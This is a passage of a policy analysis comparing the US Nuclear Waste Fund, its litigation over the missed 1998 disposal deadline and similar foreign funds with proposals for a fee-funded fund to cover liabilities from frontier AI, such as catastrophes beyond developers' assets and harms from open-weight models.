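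The Swedish fund's investments returned 5.49 percent in 2024, or 4.69 percent after inflation (Nuclear Waste Fund, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025). One year is weak evidence of long-term returns, and a fund that takes more investment risk can lose money. But an extra 1.5 percentage points on the US balance would bring in about $750 million a year, as much as the fee used to raise.

Finland has made the most progress on a repository, but its fund is only part of the reason. Posiva, a company owned by the country's two nuclear utilities, built the Onkalo repository, and the utilities pay for the work as it proceeds. The state's fund holds security in case they fail and the state has to finish the work. The two utilities and a research institute each own a share of the fund's assets, which were about €2.8 billion at the end of 2023.

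Finland's Onkalo repository received its operating licence in October 2026, 22 years after construction began. It can hold waste containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, about 400 metres underground (Zaremba, 2026, *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste*). Posiva (2026) was aiming to be ready to start disposal before the end of the year. A Washington Post op-ed that Zaremba quotes attributes Onkalo's progress to four decades of steady policy through changes of government and to the continued cooperation of the host municipality, Eurajoki. Better rules for the US fund could not have supplied that policy stability or local cooperation.

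In 2017 Germany's nuclear operators paid about €24 billion into a new foundation, KENFO, and the federal government took over responsibility for storing and burying their waste. The payment included a premium of about 35 percent for the risk that costs would exceed the forecast. In exchange, the operators owe nothing more for disposal even if the premium proves too small, though they still have to dismantle their own plants. This gave them the certainty that US utilities were promised in 1982 and left German taxpayers with the risk of delay and overruns. The foundation reimburses the government for its spending on storage and on the search for a disposal site. That search is decades behind its original target of 2031.

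Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund covers the decommissioning of eight nuclear power stations that the French company EDF bought in 2009, most of which have closed or will close within a few years. The fund's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) gives total assets of about £20.7 billion in March 2025. About £16 billion of this is in the government's National Loans Fund, so here too the state has borrowed most of the money meant to protect it. The other £4 billion or so is in a mixed portfolio that has grown by 6.9 percent a year over the past decade. The fund is legally independent, but the government still added more than £10 billion of taxpayers' money in 2020 and 2022 as decommissioning estimates rose.

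### Proposals for a separate US body

An official advisory panel studied alternatives to Department of Energy control of the US programme in 1984, soon after the fund was created. In 2012 the Blue Ribbon Commission, which the Obama administration appointed after abandoning Yucca Mountain, recommended a federal corporation like the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned electricity company. The commission thought the Department lacked public trust and had too many other duties. In July 2025 eight groups, including the nuclear industry's main lobby, state regulators and communities near nuclear sites, asked the Secretary of Energy for a single-purpose organisation with "sustainable, annual access" to the fund and its interest (NARUC (2025)).

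In the most detailed version, by Barrett and colleagues, Congress would charter a corporation, provisionally called NuCorp, that reactor owners would set up and mostly control. Each year the Treasury would transfer the fund's interest, about $1.8 billion, to NuCorp without a further vote. NuCorp would put any money it did not need in escrow and would eventually gain access to the principal. It would also decide when to restart the fee, base the amount on documented costs, and send its proposal to Congress.

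The interest alone would be a large budget. The programme spent $7.5 billion on the first repository between 1983 and 2025, which is about four years of interest at the current rate. But the fund would stop growing once NuCorp took the interest, and inflation would reduce the value of the principal. The D.C. Circuit's estimate that the fund could reach $66 billion without more fees assumed that the interest stayed in the fund.

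The main obstacle is the budget rule that left the money idle. A transfer of $1.8 billion a year to a body outside the government would normally count as about $18 billion of new federal spending over ten years, so Congress would have to accept a larger deficit or find savings elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues cite a precedent in the Great American Outdoors Act of 2020, which made certain revenues available for national parks and public lands "without further appropriation or fiscal year limitation". Similar wording could release the waste fund's money. Some earlier bills took the easier route of offering a new organisation ready access to future fee payments, as the American Nuclear Society's *Take steps on SNF and HLW disposal* notes, but the fee is now zero.

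In July 2026 the Trump administration proposed that Congress restart the fee and end Yucca Mountain's status as the sole repository site. Mike Levin, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House caucus on spent fuel, welcomed the general direction. He thought a new fee might work if payments depended on milestones, but said the government should first use "the money already in the Nuclear Waste Fund" (Acharya 2026, *Congress welcomes Trump’s nuclear waste plan*). When Acharya wrote, Congress had passed neither change and its leaders showed no hurry to act.

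### The case for a yearly vote

There are serious arguments for yearly appropriation. The US Constitution requires an appropriation made by law before anyone can draw money from the Treasury, and a yearly vote makes officials justify their plans to legislators whom voters can remove. Electricity customers had no choice about paying the fee, so they have a reason to want elected oversight of the spending.

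A corporation run by reactor owners would also have its own interests. Owners want the fuel off their sites, and a temporary store would achieve that as well as a permanent repository. Because of this risk, Barrett and colleagues recommended a legal limit on the size of any temporary store until a repository site is settled. Most of them favoured a limit of 20,000 tons, while others favoured up to 100,000. They also disagreed about whether the corporation's board should choose its own advisory committee, because some feared it would pick friendly members.

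The Department's current budget request, for fiscal 2027, lists the costs of its new innovation campuses, including the "treatment" of spent fuel, among the things the fund may pay for. The list in its previous request (Department of Energy (2025)) had no such item. Treatment could include reprocessing, which Barrett and colleagues would bar the fund from subsidising. Because Congress votes on the spending each year, it can refuse the item. If the money flowed automatically, opponents would need a new law or a lawsuit to stop it.

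But the yearly vote also gives a few legislators great power over a programme that needs decades of steady work. John Kennedy of Louisiana chairs the Senate subcommittee that writes the energy and water bill. In July, when his state was on the Department's shortlist, he said he would need to learn "a lot more" before supporting the plan. His caution was reasonable for a senator from Louisiana, but he also has the most influence over the money for every other state's waste. Congress also has little incentive to act, because the damages for the government's failure to collect the fuel come from a permanent account that needs no vote. A committee that appropriates almost nothing for disposal leaves more room under its spending ceiling for other programmes, and the cost of the delay appears elsewhere in the budget.

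Sweden's arrangements suggest that the public can control the money without a yearly vote. Parliament set the money's purpose in law. The National Debt Office (Riksgälden), which has no stake in the work, approves payments from the fund and audits how recipients use them, as it explains in its consultation on the next round of fees, *Remiss av kärnavfallsavgifter, finansierings- och kompletteringsbelopp för reaktorinnehavare 2027–2029*. NuCorp's safeguards are weaker. It would send annual reports to Congress and state regulators and face committee hearings, but no outside body would approve its payments in advance.

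The law creating a fund for AI harms would have to make the same choice. If Congress kept the yearly vote, people harmed by an AI system might wait for an appropriation even while the fund held enough to pay them, and their claims would compete with dams and research for room under a spending ceiling. If Congress made payments automatic, it would need an independent agency to check claims and would have to count the full cost in its budget forecasts at the start.

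## The missed 1998 deadline and who has paid for it

The case for a fee on AI assumed that the government would deliver what it promised in return, or pay if it did not. The government missed the 1998 deadline for nuclear waste. Four appeals court rulings between 1996 and 2002 established that it owed damages and that the money could not come from the Nuclear Waste Fund, but no fuel was moved as a result.

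By 1993 owners had been paying the fee for ten years, and a repository at Yucca Mountain was at least a decade from completion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982*, a 2012 survey of the litigation, they wrote to ask the Department of Energy how it would meet the 1998 deadline. The Department replied informally that its duty to take the fuel would start only when a repository was ready. In 1995, after inviting public comment, it formally adopted that position. It said it would have neither a repository nor a temporary store by 1998, could not begin taking fuel before 2010, and had no legal authority to store fuel in the meantime.

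### How owners won the right to sue

The Indiana Michigan Power Company challenged the 1995 announcement in the D.C. Circuit. The dispute was over two neighbouring clauses of the 1982 Act. One requires the Secretary of Energy to take title to (legal ownership of) spent fuel after a repository opens. The other requires the Secretary, in return for the fees, to "dispose of" the fuel beginning no later than 31 January 1998. The Department argued that the clauses should be read together, because it could not dispose of fuel it did not own. It also pointed out that the Act defines "disposal" as placing fuel in a repository. On this reading, it had no duty to dispose of the fuel until it had a repository. The Standard Contract, which the Department had drafted, gave this reading some support, because it said the Department's services would begin by the deadline but "after commencement of facility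 operations".

In *Indiana Michigan Power Company v. Department of Energy* (1996), the court ruled that the Department had to start disposing of spent fuel by the 1998 deadline even without a repository. Only the clause on title mentions a repository, and the judges noted that nuclear law often separates ownership of material from other responsibilities for it, so the Department could take charge of fuel before owning it. They read "dispose of" in its ordinary sense of getting rid of something. They also stressed that the fuel's owners were already paying fees in exchange for disposal. The Department's reading had some basis in the text, since Congress had defined "disposal" as placement in a repository. But it would have let the Department collect fees indefinitely and postpone its own duty by failing to build one.

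The Department then told owners again that it would miss the deadline, and this time it denied owing them anything for the delay. It cited a clause of the Standard Contract that excuses a party from damages when the cause of its failure is beyond its control and not its fault, and argued that the lack of a repository made the delay unavoidable. Several owners asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to carry out a legal duty, to make the Department start taking fuel.

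They got part of what they wanted in *Northern States Power Company v. Department of Energy* (1997). The court would not order the Department to take the fuel, because judges grant such an order, called mandamus, only where the applicant has no other adequate remedy, and the contract had a procedure for compensating delay that was "potentially adequate". The court also did not release owners from the fee. But it did forbid the Department to treat the lack of a repository as an unavoidable delay, because it had rejected another form of that argument the year before.

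That prohibition removed the government's best defence from every later suit. In 2006 the government persuaded a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for money claims against the United States, that the D.C. Circuit had ruled on contract disputes that belonged to the claims court. The judge declared the 1997 order void. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the claims court, reversed that decision by eleven votes to one in January 2010. It held that the D.C. Circuit had enforced a duty in the Act and had not interpreted the contract.

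By then the "potentially adequate" remedy had proved of little use. When owners sued for damages after the deadline passed, the government argued that the contract already dealt with avoidable delays. If one party causes such a delay, the contract adjusts charges and schedules to reflect the other party's extra costs. Owners would have had to apply for this adjustment through the Department's own dispute procedure, and could have received at most a change in what they owed.

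The Federal Circuit rejected this defence in *Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company v. United States* (2000). The clause covers delays in the delivery, acceptance or transport of waste, and the judges reasoned that such delays can arise only after the parties have begun to perform, which the Department had not done. Adjusting charges also could not make up for what owners had already spent on storage. The ruling allowed owners to sue for ordinary damages.

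Tjoflat later asked how the same remedy could be good enough to block an order in 1997 but not a lawsuit in 2000. The Federal Circuit's answer was that the D.C. Circuit had needed to find only that another remedy might exist and had not decided how much it covered. The two rulings are legally consistent, but together they hurt owners, who were denied an order to remove the fuel because of a contract remedy that another court then found inadequate. From 2000 on, owners could realistically expect only money.

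### Why the Nuclear Waste Fund may not pay for the breach

In July 2000, just before the Maine Yankee ruling, the Department settled with Exelon, a large nuclear operator. Exelon gave up its claim in return for credits against the one-mill fee, which reimbursed its storage costs. The Department planned to offer similar terms to the whole industry, but Alabama Power, Carolina Power & Light and other owners sued to stop it. Their suit led to Tjoflat's 2002 judgment, which also preserved the Secretary's power to adjust the fee.

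The other owners first had to show that the Department's deal with Exelon injured them. Judge Tjoflat reasoned that because fees had to cover the program's full cost, the other owners would have to make up any money Exelon did not pay, either through a higher fee or by losing a reduction they would otherwise have received. The Department wanted them to wait until the fee changed. Tjoflat replied that forecasts of waste costs were so vague that nobody could ever win such a challenge, and the Department could then buy "a fleet of yachts for its staff" out of the fund.

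On the main question, the court treated a credit as a payment, because forgiving a company's fee so that it can pay for storage has the same effect as collecting the fee and sending the money back. The Act allows spending from the fund only on disposal, and Tjoflat called paying to keep fuel at a reactor the opposite of disposing of it. The Act's examples of permitted spending, such as developing a repository and transporting fuel to it, all advance disposal or support a repository. Congress had also created a separate Interim Storage Fund, paid for by the owners who used it, for cases where the government provided extra storage at reactors. The Exelon deal also violated the Act's requirements that everyone be charged the same fee and that Congress receive a report before any change.

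The court also reasoned that if the Department could pay for its breach out of the fund, it could count the damages as a programme cost and raise the fee to cover them, so the injured parties would finance their own compensation. Owners who neither sued nor settled would pay for those who did. The court thought that making owners pay for other companies' storage would raise a serious constitutional question about taking private property.

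Finally, the Department argued that it had to be able to use the waste fund because the Judgment Fund, the permanent Treasury account for court judgments and settlements, was not available for these claims. Tjoflat doubted this and added that, even if it were true, the Department would have to ask Congress for the money. In practice, the damages have come from the Judgment Fund, not the Nuclear Waste Fund. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2012 that the Judgment Fund had covered all the damages paid up to then, and the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* gave it as the source again in 2024.

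The ruling protected the money that electricity customers had paid, but it put no pressure on the Department. The Department records the damages in its accounts among "costs not assigned to programs", and they do not reduce any programme's budget.

### Partial breach and how courts measure the damage

When one side breaks a contract, the other can usually treat the breach as either total or partial. Treating it as total ends the contract and allows one suit for all past and future losses. Treating it as partial keeps the contract in force, but the injured party can recover only the costs it has incurred by the time of trial and must sue again for later ones.

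Owners have sued for partial breach, and the courts doubt that they could do anything else. A reactor needs a Standard Contract to get or keep its licence. The Act gives owners nowhere else to send their spent fuel, and it requires them to pay for disposal whether or not the contract survives. Most owners also want the contract to continue. In 2006 a judge asked why the court should not declare it void, and more than 30 utilities objected. Without the contract, they would probably have had to dispose of the fuel themselves. By 2005 the Department had stopped disputing that it was in partial breach in most cases.

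Because the contract stayed in force, owners had to keep paying for a service they were not receiving. They paid about $12 billion between the missed deadline and May 2014, when collection ended, assuming payments of $750 million a year.

To measure the damage, the court compares what the owner spent because of the breach with what it would have spent if the Department had performed:

damages = actual storage costs − storage costs had the government taken the fuel on time

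The actual costs come from the owner's books. They mainly cover building, licensing and running dry storage, and they can start before 1998, because owners who realised the Department would miss the deadline had to prepare for it. The second term is hypothetical, so the court has to decide in which year the Department would have collected each batch of fuel from each plant.

Under the Standard Contract, the Department must generally take the oldest fuel first, counting from the date it left the reactor. Van Ness Feldman's *Legal Background and Questions Concerning the Federal Government's Contractual Obligations* (2010), a law firm's memorandum for the Blue Ribbon Commission, explains that owners may swap places in this queue with the Department's consent. The Department may also move closed plants forward, though by 2010 it had declined to do so.

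What the government owes depends on the speed of the queue as much as its order. The Department published a schedule of how much fuel it would accept each year in 1987, and a slower one in 1991. Under the slower schedule, most plants would have kept their fuel longer even without a breach, so the government would have owed less. In 2008 the Federal Circuit chose the 1987 schedule because it best reflected what the parties had expected. The court thought the 1991 figures were probably a litigation strategy to reduce damages for a breach the Department already knew was coming.

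Suppose a closed plant spends $10 million a year guarding its casks, and the last of its fuel would have left in 2005 under the 1987 schedule. The owner can claim the full $10 million for every year from 2006. It may get little for 2003, because some fuel would still have been on the site and needed guards anyway. Courts also subtract money the owner saved by responding to the breach. For example, they have reduced awards to utilities that switched to more highly enriched fuel and saved money in each refuelling cycle.

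This method compensates owners without estimating how long the breach will last, but it leads to repeated lawsuits. Owners had filed about 78 by early 2012. The law firm Bradley (2024) reported that the operator of the closed Vermont Yankee plant won a ruling in July 2024 in a case dating from 2018.

Van Ness Feldman advised that once the Department began collecting fuel, it would owe no further damages for the fuel it had accepted, but owners would keep claiming damages for fuel still waiting at the plants. The Department might reduce its liability by taking title to fuel at the plants, but only if it also took over all the storage costs. To fulfill the contract, it would still have to remove and dispose of the fuel. Congress could allow the Nuclear Waste Fund to pay for storage at reactor sites, but owners might then sue to recover the money, arguing that the contract had promised something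 else.

### The Yankee companies

Connecticut Yankee, Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic each owned a single nuclear plant in New England. All three plants had stopped generating electricity by the end of 1996, before the government's deadline, and the companies had finished dismantling them by 2007. The companies remain in business only because the spent fuel is still at the sites, in steel casks on concrete pads, and federal rules require them to guard, monitor and license it.

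The three companies began suing in 1998 and have completed five rounds of litigation. The first four produced nearly $500 million in judgments, including $103.2 million from the fourth, according to The Times Record's *U.S. still has no place for spent nuclear fuel*. The fifth covered 2017 to 2021, when the companies spent $145 million, or nearly $10 million a year for each site, while having no electricity to sell.

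In the fifth round, the government did not dispute the breach or the $145 million, but argued that the Yankee companies had lost nothing. Federal regulations require plant owners to hold decommissioning trusts, which customers' payments fund to cover dismantling and related costs. The companies had paid for storage from their trusts, which had earned nearly $185 million in investment gains over the same five years. The government argued that these gains should reduce the award to zero, because paying damages as well would give the companies a windfall.

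The Court of Federal Claims rejected this in February 2024, and the Federal Circuit affirmed its decision on 4 September 2026. *DOE's Nuclear Waste Breach* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning. The judges held that gains count against damages only if they come from something the injured party did to reduce its loss. A utility that changes its fuel to save money has done that. The Yankees' storage costs, by contrast, did not depend on the stock market.

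The court also found the gains too weakly connected to the breach, calling them a "remote consequence" of the government's failure. The companies had set up the trusts in 1984, fourteen years before the missed deadline, because federal law required it.

The government's strongest point was probably that the trusts still existed only because the fuel had not been collected. If the Department had collected it on time, the companies would have closed the trusts and there would have been no gains from 2017 to 2021. But federal rules would then have returned the remaining money to the customers who had contributed it, and they could have invested it themselves. The trust money belongs to those customers in either case. Taking $145 million of storage costs out of the trusts without replacing it would have made customers pay for the government's breach. In 2002, the Eleventh Circuit had refused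 to let the government do that through the waste fund.

The ruling matters beyond New England because the Federal Circuit issued it as a precedential opinion, according to Fed Circuit Blog, so it binds later cases. Other owners of closed plants hold similar trusts, and a win for the government could have cut many future awards. The Yankees are already seeking damages for the next period. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* that Connecticut Yankee asked for a sixth round in April 2026.

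### What taxpayers have paid

The Judgment Fund has paid owners a total of $12.2 billion for the government's failure to take their fuel, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $12.2 Billion Nuclear Waste Bill* (2026). The figure probably runs to September 2025, the end of the last fiscal year with published accounts. It is more than the $11.5 billion that the waste programme spent between 1983 and that date on preparing to take the fuel.

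Payments were about $500 million in fiscal 2024 and, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025), $1,122 million in fiscal 2025. Payments depend on when cases end and settlements fall due, so one high year does not establish a trend. A search in early December 2026 found no figure for fiscal 2026.

Most of the cost is still to come. In 2024 the Department estimated that it would owe between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion more. The range reflects different assumptions about how long today's reactors will run, and the estimate also depends on when the Department expects to start taking fuel. In fiscal 2025 it added another $1,084 million to the estimate, about as much as the government paid out that year.

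The Department's earlier forecasts were much lower. Around 2012 it expected damages to reach about $20.8 billion if it started taking fuel by 2020, plus roughly $500 million for each further year of delay. In May 2024 it gave initial approval to a temporary federal store that could open by 2046. Under the old formula, a 2046 start would have brought the total to about $34 billion, but payments up to September 2024 plus the newer estimate come to $49 billion to $56 billion. Inflation explains part of the gap, and longer reactor lives, which mean more fuel to store, may explain some of the rest.

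At the upper end, the damages for the delay would exceed the $51 billion in the Nuclear Waste Fund. Taxpayers would pay those damages, and the fund would still have to pay for a repository.

### A weaker promise to new reactors

Companies planned a group of new reactors in the 2000s, and each needed a contract with the Department. The Department wrote an amended contract rather than offer the 1983 terms, under which it was already losing in court. It has used the amended contract for new reactors for about 17 years.

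The Department now has until ten years after a reactor's licence expires, including any extension, to finish taking its fuel, one of the most important changes that Bowen and Ponangi (2026) identify in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*. A reactor that runs for 60 years could therefore keep its fuel for 70 years before the Department breached the contract. In 2010 a Department official told Congress that liability for a reactor opening in 2020 would probably not arise until the end of the century.

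If the Department misses that date, the amended contract also caps damages at $5 million a year, in January 2008 dollars adjusted for inflation. During the Yankees' fifth claim period, the cap would have been about $6 million a year, while each of their sites cost nearly $10 million a year. A similar company with the amended contract would have to find more than a third of its storage costs elsewhere.

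The owner of a new reactor might receive nothing if the Department is late. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit barred the Department from using the missing repository as an excuse under the original contract. But in the contract for new reactors, the clause on unavoidable delay now covers acts "or inaction of Congress" that prevent the Department from accepting fuel on time. The Department can therefore argue that it has no repository because Congress did not authorise or pay for one, and the contract appears to accept that excuse. Since the Department can build a repository only with money from Congress, it could probably make this argument about almost any long delay.

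The Department never published the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and does not appear to have explained the changes. The public could comment on the original contract in 1983. Bowen and Ponangi recommend that Congress press the Department to move the date forward and remove the exemption for congressional inaction, or at least hold a hearing. They accept that the changes make sense as a way to limit federal liability and expect the Justice Department might oppose reversing them.

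The amended terms have a reasonable defence. The original contract committed taxpayers to unlimited damages for a failure that the Department could not fix alone, and repeating it would have added to a bill already in the billions. A company that signs the new contract also knows what it is getting and can include decades of storage in the price of its electricity. But under the new contract the Department can remove the fuel so late, and faces such weak penalties, that it has little reason to prepare. It is also harder for a company to save for storage that lasts long after its reactor closes than for storage that ends on a known date.

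The amended contract could soon govern far more fuel. In May 2025 the Trump administration set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, about four times the current total. If the additional 300 gigawatts produced waste at the same rate as today's reactors, they would discharge about 6,600 tons a year, three times the current amount.

### Who bears the loss

Federal taxpayers have borne the largest direct cost. The $12.2 billion in damages comes to about $90 per US household, and the upper estimate of what remains to be paid would add more than $330. The damages have shifted part of the cost of nuclear waste onto many households that have never used much nuclear electricity.

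Plant owners are closer to full compensation than anyone else, but they have to wait for it. The Yankee companies did not get an appeals court ruling on money they spent in 2017 until September 2026, by which time prices had risen by about a third. Owners also pay lawyers for each new round of litigation, and they remain responsible for fuel they cannot legally send anywhere else. Companies with the amended contract will bear much more of the risk.

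Electricity customers paid the fee, and where regulators set prices based on costs, they also paid for the extra storage. In *Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. United States* (2006), the Court of Federal Claims put the disposal fees reflected in the three Yankee companies' rates at about $440.5 million, including sums the companies still owed. Their customers have since received about $396 million from the damages awards as reimbursement for storage, but their disposal fees remain in the Nuclear Waste Fund and have not yet paid for any disposal. As taxpayers, these customers also helped fund the awards. Customers elsewhere may have recovered less, because a plant that sells at market prices does not have to pass an award on to them.

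The government's promise to collect the fuel was in practice also a promise to host towns, but they have no contract with the Department, so they cannot claim damages of this kind. The awards cover what owners spend on casks and guards, not what a town loses when a site stays closed to other uses or the burden on residents of living near fuel they expected to leave in 1998. Towns with closed plants are affected most, because they lost the jobs and most of the business when the reactor shut.

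Later generations will inherit the fuel and will have to move it, perhaps after repacking it if the casks have aged. The fund will help pay for this, but taxpayers at the time will have to supply the cash. For fuel from a reactor that opens in the 2030s, the Department's obligation under the amended contract could fall due after 2100, when everyone who signed the contract will have left office and most of the customers who used the electricity will have died.

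## What could count as a deferred liability of frontier AI

Anyone who opens a reactor in the 2030s knows that it will produce spent fuel that somebody will have to dispose of, perhaps after 2100. The first premise of the case for copying the Nuclear Waste Fund was that AI has a similarly foreseeable cost. This is harder to establish for AI, because most of the costs people fear from it have not happened and may never happen.

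### The accounting test

A homeowner with an ageing roof has a deferred liability. The roof will need replacing, so the owner can save for it. The risk of the house burning down is a contingent liability. Saving is a poor way to prepare for a fire, because it may happen before the owner has saved enough, or not at all.

The US government has a written test for which costs belong in its own accounts. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) sets the rules for federal agencies, and FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 5* (1995) defines a liability as a probable future payment, or other sacrifice, that results from something that has already happened. An agency must record a contingent liability on its balance sheet when three conditions hold:

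- A past event has occurred, such as the agency breaking a contract.
- A payment is probable, which means more likely than not. For lawsuits the word means only "likely", because "more likely than not" suggests more precision than anyone can have about a court case.
- The payment is measurable, which means that the agency can make a reasonable estimate in money.

If an agency estimates a loss as a range and no figure in it is better than the others, it records the lowest. The Department of Energy would therefore record $37.6 billion, the low end of its 2024 estimate of what it still owed for missing the 1998 deadline. An agency discloses a loss that is more than remote but less than probable in a note to the accounts, and may leave out a remote loss.

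Spent fuel easily meets the first two conditions, because the reactor has already irradiated it and somebody will certainly have to pay to isolate it. Only the date and the cost are uncertain, so it is a deferred liability but hardly a contingent one. The damages for late collection were contingent, because they depended on lawsuits that the government might have won. They became probable only as owners won their cases between 1996 and 2002.

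The standard treats harm that the government did not cause differently. If a tornado wrecks a town, the federal government has no liability until Congress authorises or appropriates relief and someone does the work or becomes entitled to a payment. FASAB puts toxic waste from private companies in the same class, and harm from a private company's AI model would presumably belong there too. The government would then have no liability for that harm, however likely it was, until Congress chose to pay. Congress would make that choice in advance if it promised to compensate victims in return for a fee from developers.

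A cost can fail this test and still deserve attention. An agency facing a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion loss would record nothing on its balance sheet, even though the expected cost is $10 billion. The test is useful because it separates costs that people can save for from those that require insurance or some other way of sharing a loss.

### Four questions for each candidate

There must also be some connection between the cost and the activity on which the fee is charged, and a bargain like the one made in 1982 needs a government that can do what it promises. Each possible AI liability therefore raises four questions. Will the cost arise? Can anyone estimate it? Does it grow with use? Can a public body settle it in full, by doing the work or paying the bill?

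Even for spent fuel, the answer is not clearly yes to all four questions. The cost will arise, and the quantity of waste grows with the electricity sold. Finland has shown that a country can build and license a repository. But the Department of Energy could measure the amount of waste far more accurately than it could estimate the cost of burying it, and its 2013 forecasts of the fund's final balance differed by almost $7 trillion. A rule that allowed funds only for precisely known costs would have excluded nuclear waste.

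These questions need a separate answer for each candidate below, because AI has no single cost. Ha-Chi Tran, in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts risks by how complex they are and how long a response takes. Tran argues that a technology with so many uses creates risks of every kind, from one chatbot's errors to attacks on infrastructure.

### A catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns

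*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that every frontier developer would be judgment-proof (unable to pay all it owed) after a large enough disaster. According to the economist Steven Shavell, a company that cannot pay in full will disregard any possible damages beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies the argument to start-ups that sell legal help from AI. These start-ups often have little money and limit their liability in their terms of service.

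Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause a loss of $500 billion, and a $1 billion safety measure would lower the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The measure would prevent $5 billion of expected losses, five times its cost. But the developer can't pay more than $50 billion, so its expected saving is only $0.5 billion. If it considers only its own finances, it will skip the measure, and if the disaster happens, the victims will be left $450 billion short. Friedman adds that competition makes this worse, since a company that moves staff and computing power to safety may lose ground to rivals that do not.

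The seriousness of the problem depends on the size of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) focuses on damages of about $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Alphabet, which owns Google, could probably pay that from a year's profits. A younger developer that still spends more than it earns might have to raise it from investors, who would have little reason to provide it. Ordinary liability may therefore be enough for bad accidents at rich companies but fail at smaller losses when the company is poorer.

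Larger figures in this debate come from other disasters. Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion, and argues that AI could help someone cause a worse disaster. Both figures are costs of past events, and neither accounts for how likely AI is to cause a similar one. The $20 billion figure reflects how much the insurance market can cover, so it is not a forecast either.

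The available probability estimates are opinions, and they differ enormously. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, according to Friedman, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents said 25 percent or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk between 10 and 25 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at more than 50 percent. These estimates also cover the wrong event for setting a fee, since nobody could collect from a fund after human extinction. Officials would need the yearly chance of disasters that people survive. If a loss the size of Katrina's had a 1 percent chance each year, the fee would have to raise about $1.25 billion a year to match the expected cost. At 10 percent it would have to raise $12.5 billion, and nobody has the evidence to choose between these rates.

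Some proposals would make developers owe more. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, as people who use explosives often must. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill along these lines, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any twelve months. Victims could sue directly and would have six years from discovering an injury to do so. All the developers in a model's chain of development would be liable for the whole loss and would then divide it according to how much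 each contributed. Companies and people who only use or distribute the model would be exempt.

The Institute's main argument is about evidence. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, but the developer holds the records of its design, training and safety choices. Strict liability removes that burden, which is an advantage when thousands of people have the same injury and none of them can see how it happened.

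Existing law may reach further than this suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored a voluntary safety standard could be liable even if its competitors ignored it too. Going beyond existing law also has a drawback. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious about a new technology, so that people lose useful services.

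Strict liability also does not give a company more money to pay victims. In the example above, the developer would almost certainly owe $500 billion under the rule, but the victims would still receive at most $50 billion. The Institute's summary of its bill does not list any duty to hold reserves or insurance. A fund could fill the gap, but a catastrophe is a poor fit for one, judged by the four questions. Nobody knows whether it will happen, and nobody can estimate the harm. The danger depends more on what a model can do than on how many tokens a developer sells. The Institute's bill and the European Union's AI Act both use training compute as a threshold (10²⁶ operations in the bill, 10²⁵ for the Act's presumption that a model carries systemic risk). These thresholds determine which companies the rules cover, but they are little guide to how much danger each further operation adds. A government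 could compensate the survivors, but it could not undo the harm.

### Models that outlast their developers

A developer that publishes a model's parameters, also called its weights, releases an "open-weight" model. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it, even after the developer fails. The same can happen if someone steals the weights of a private model.

Ordinary lawsuits work badly here. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives patients false information, they may have a fairly clear claim against the local company. It is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything, and they would have to prove that it does in a cross-border case. In a real case, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to a foreign bribery scandal,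 but the claim did not go ahead. His case was simpler because he knew which system produced the statement and who owned it.

The Future of Life Institute bill would hold a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from an open-weight model for five years after its release. The developer could not end this liability by changing its mind, but the clause would not protect victims if the developer went bankrupt. If a developer released a model in 2027 and collapsed in 2029, victims would have three more years of claims against a company with no money. After 2032 they would need some other legal ground, even against a solvent developer. The clause also covers only catastrophes, so people who lost their savings to a scam run on the model could not use it unless their combined losses met one of the bill's thresholds.

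A published model is less like spent fuel at a closed plant than it appears. It matters much less once better models are available, because criminals who can get a newer model do not need the old one, and defenders learn what the old one can do. It also causes harm only when someone uses it, and that person is usually the first to blame and can sometimes pay. The worrying exception is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because it would still be dangerous after newer models appeared.

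Across all their users, such models will almost certainly cause some small harms, as cars do. These harms may also become measurable. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, large insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors, where it is relatively easy to identify the victim and count the loss. Claims records from those policies would be better evidence for setting a fee than expert surveys. Harm probably grows with use, but nobody meters the tokens a model produces on a private computer, so a developer would have to pay when it trained or released the model, before anyone knew how many people would use it. A public body could compensate victims afterwards, but it could not recall copies of the model.

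FASAB treats toxic waste from private companies in a similar way. The federal government may end up with the cost, especially if the company no longer exists, but the cost does not become a federal liability until Congress accepts it.

### Guarding and retiring old models

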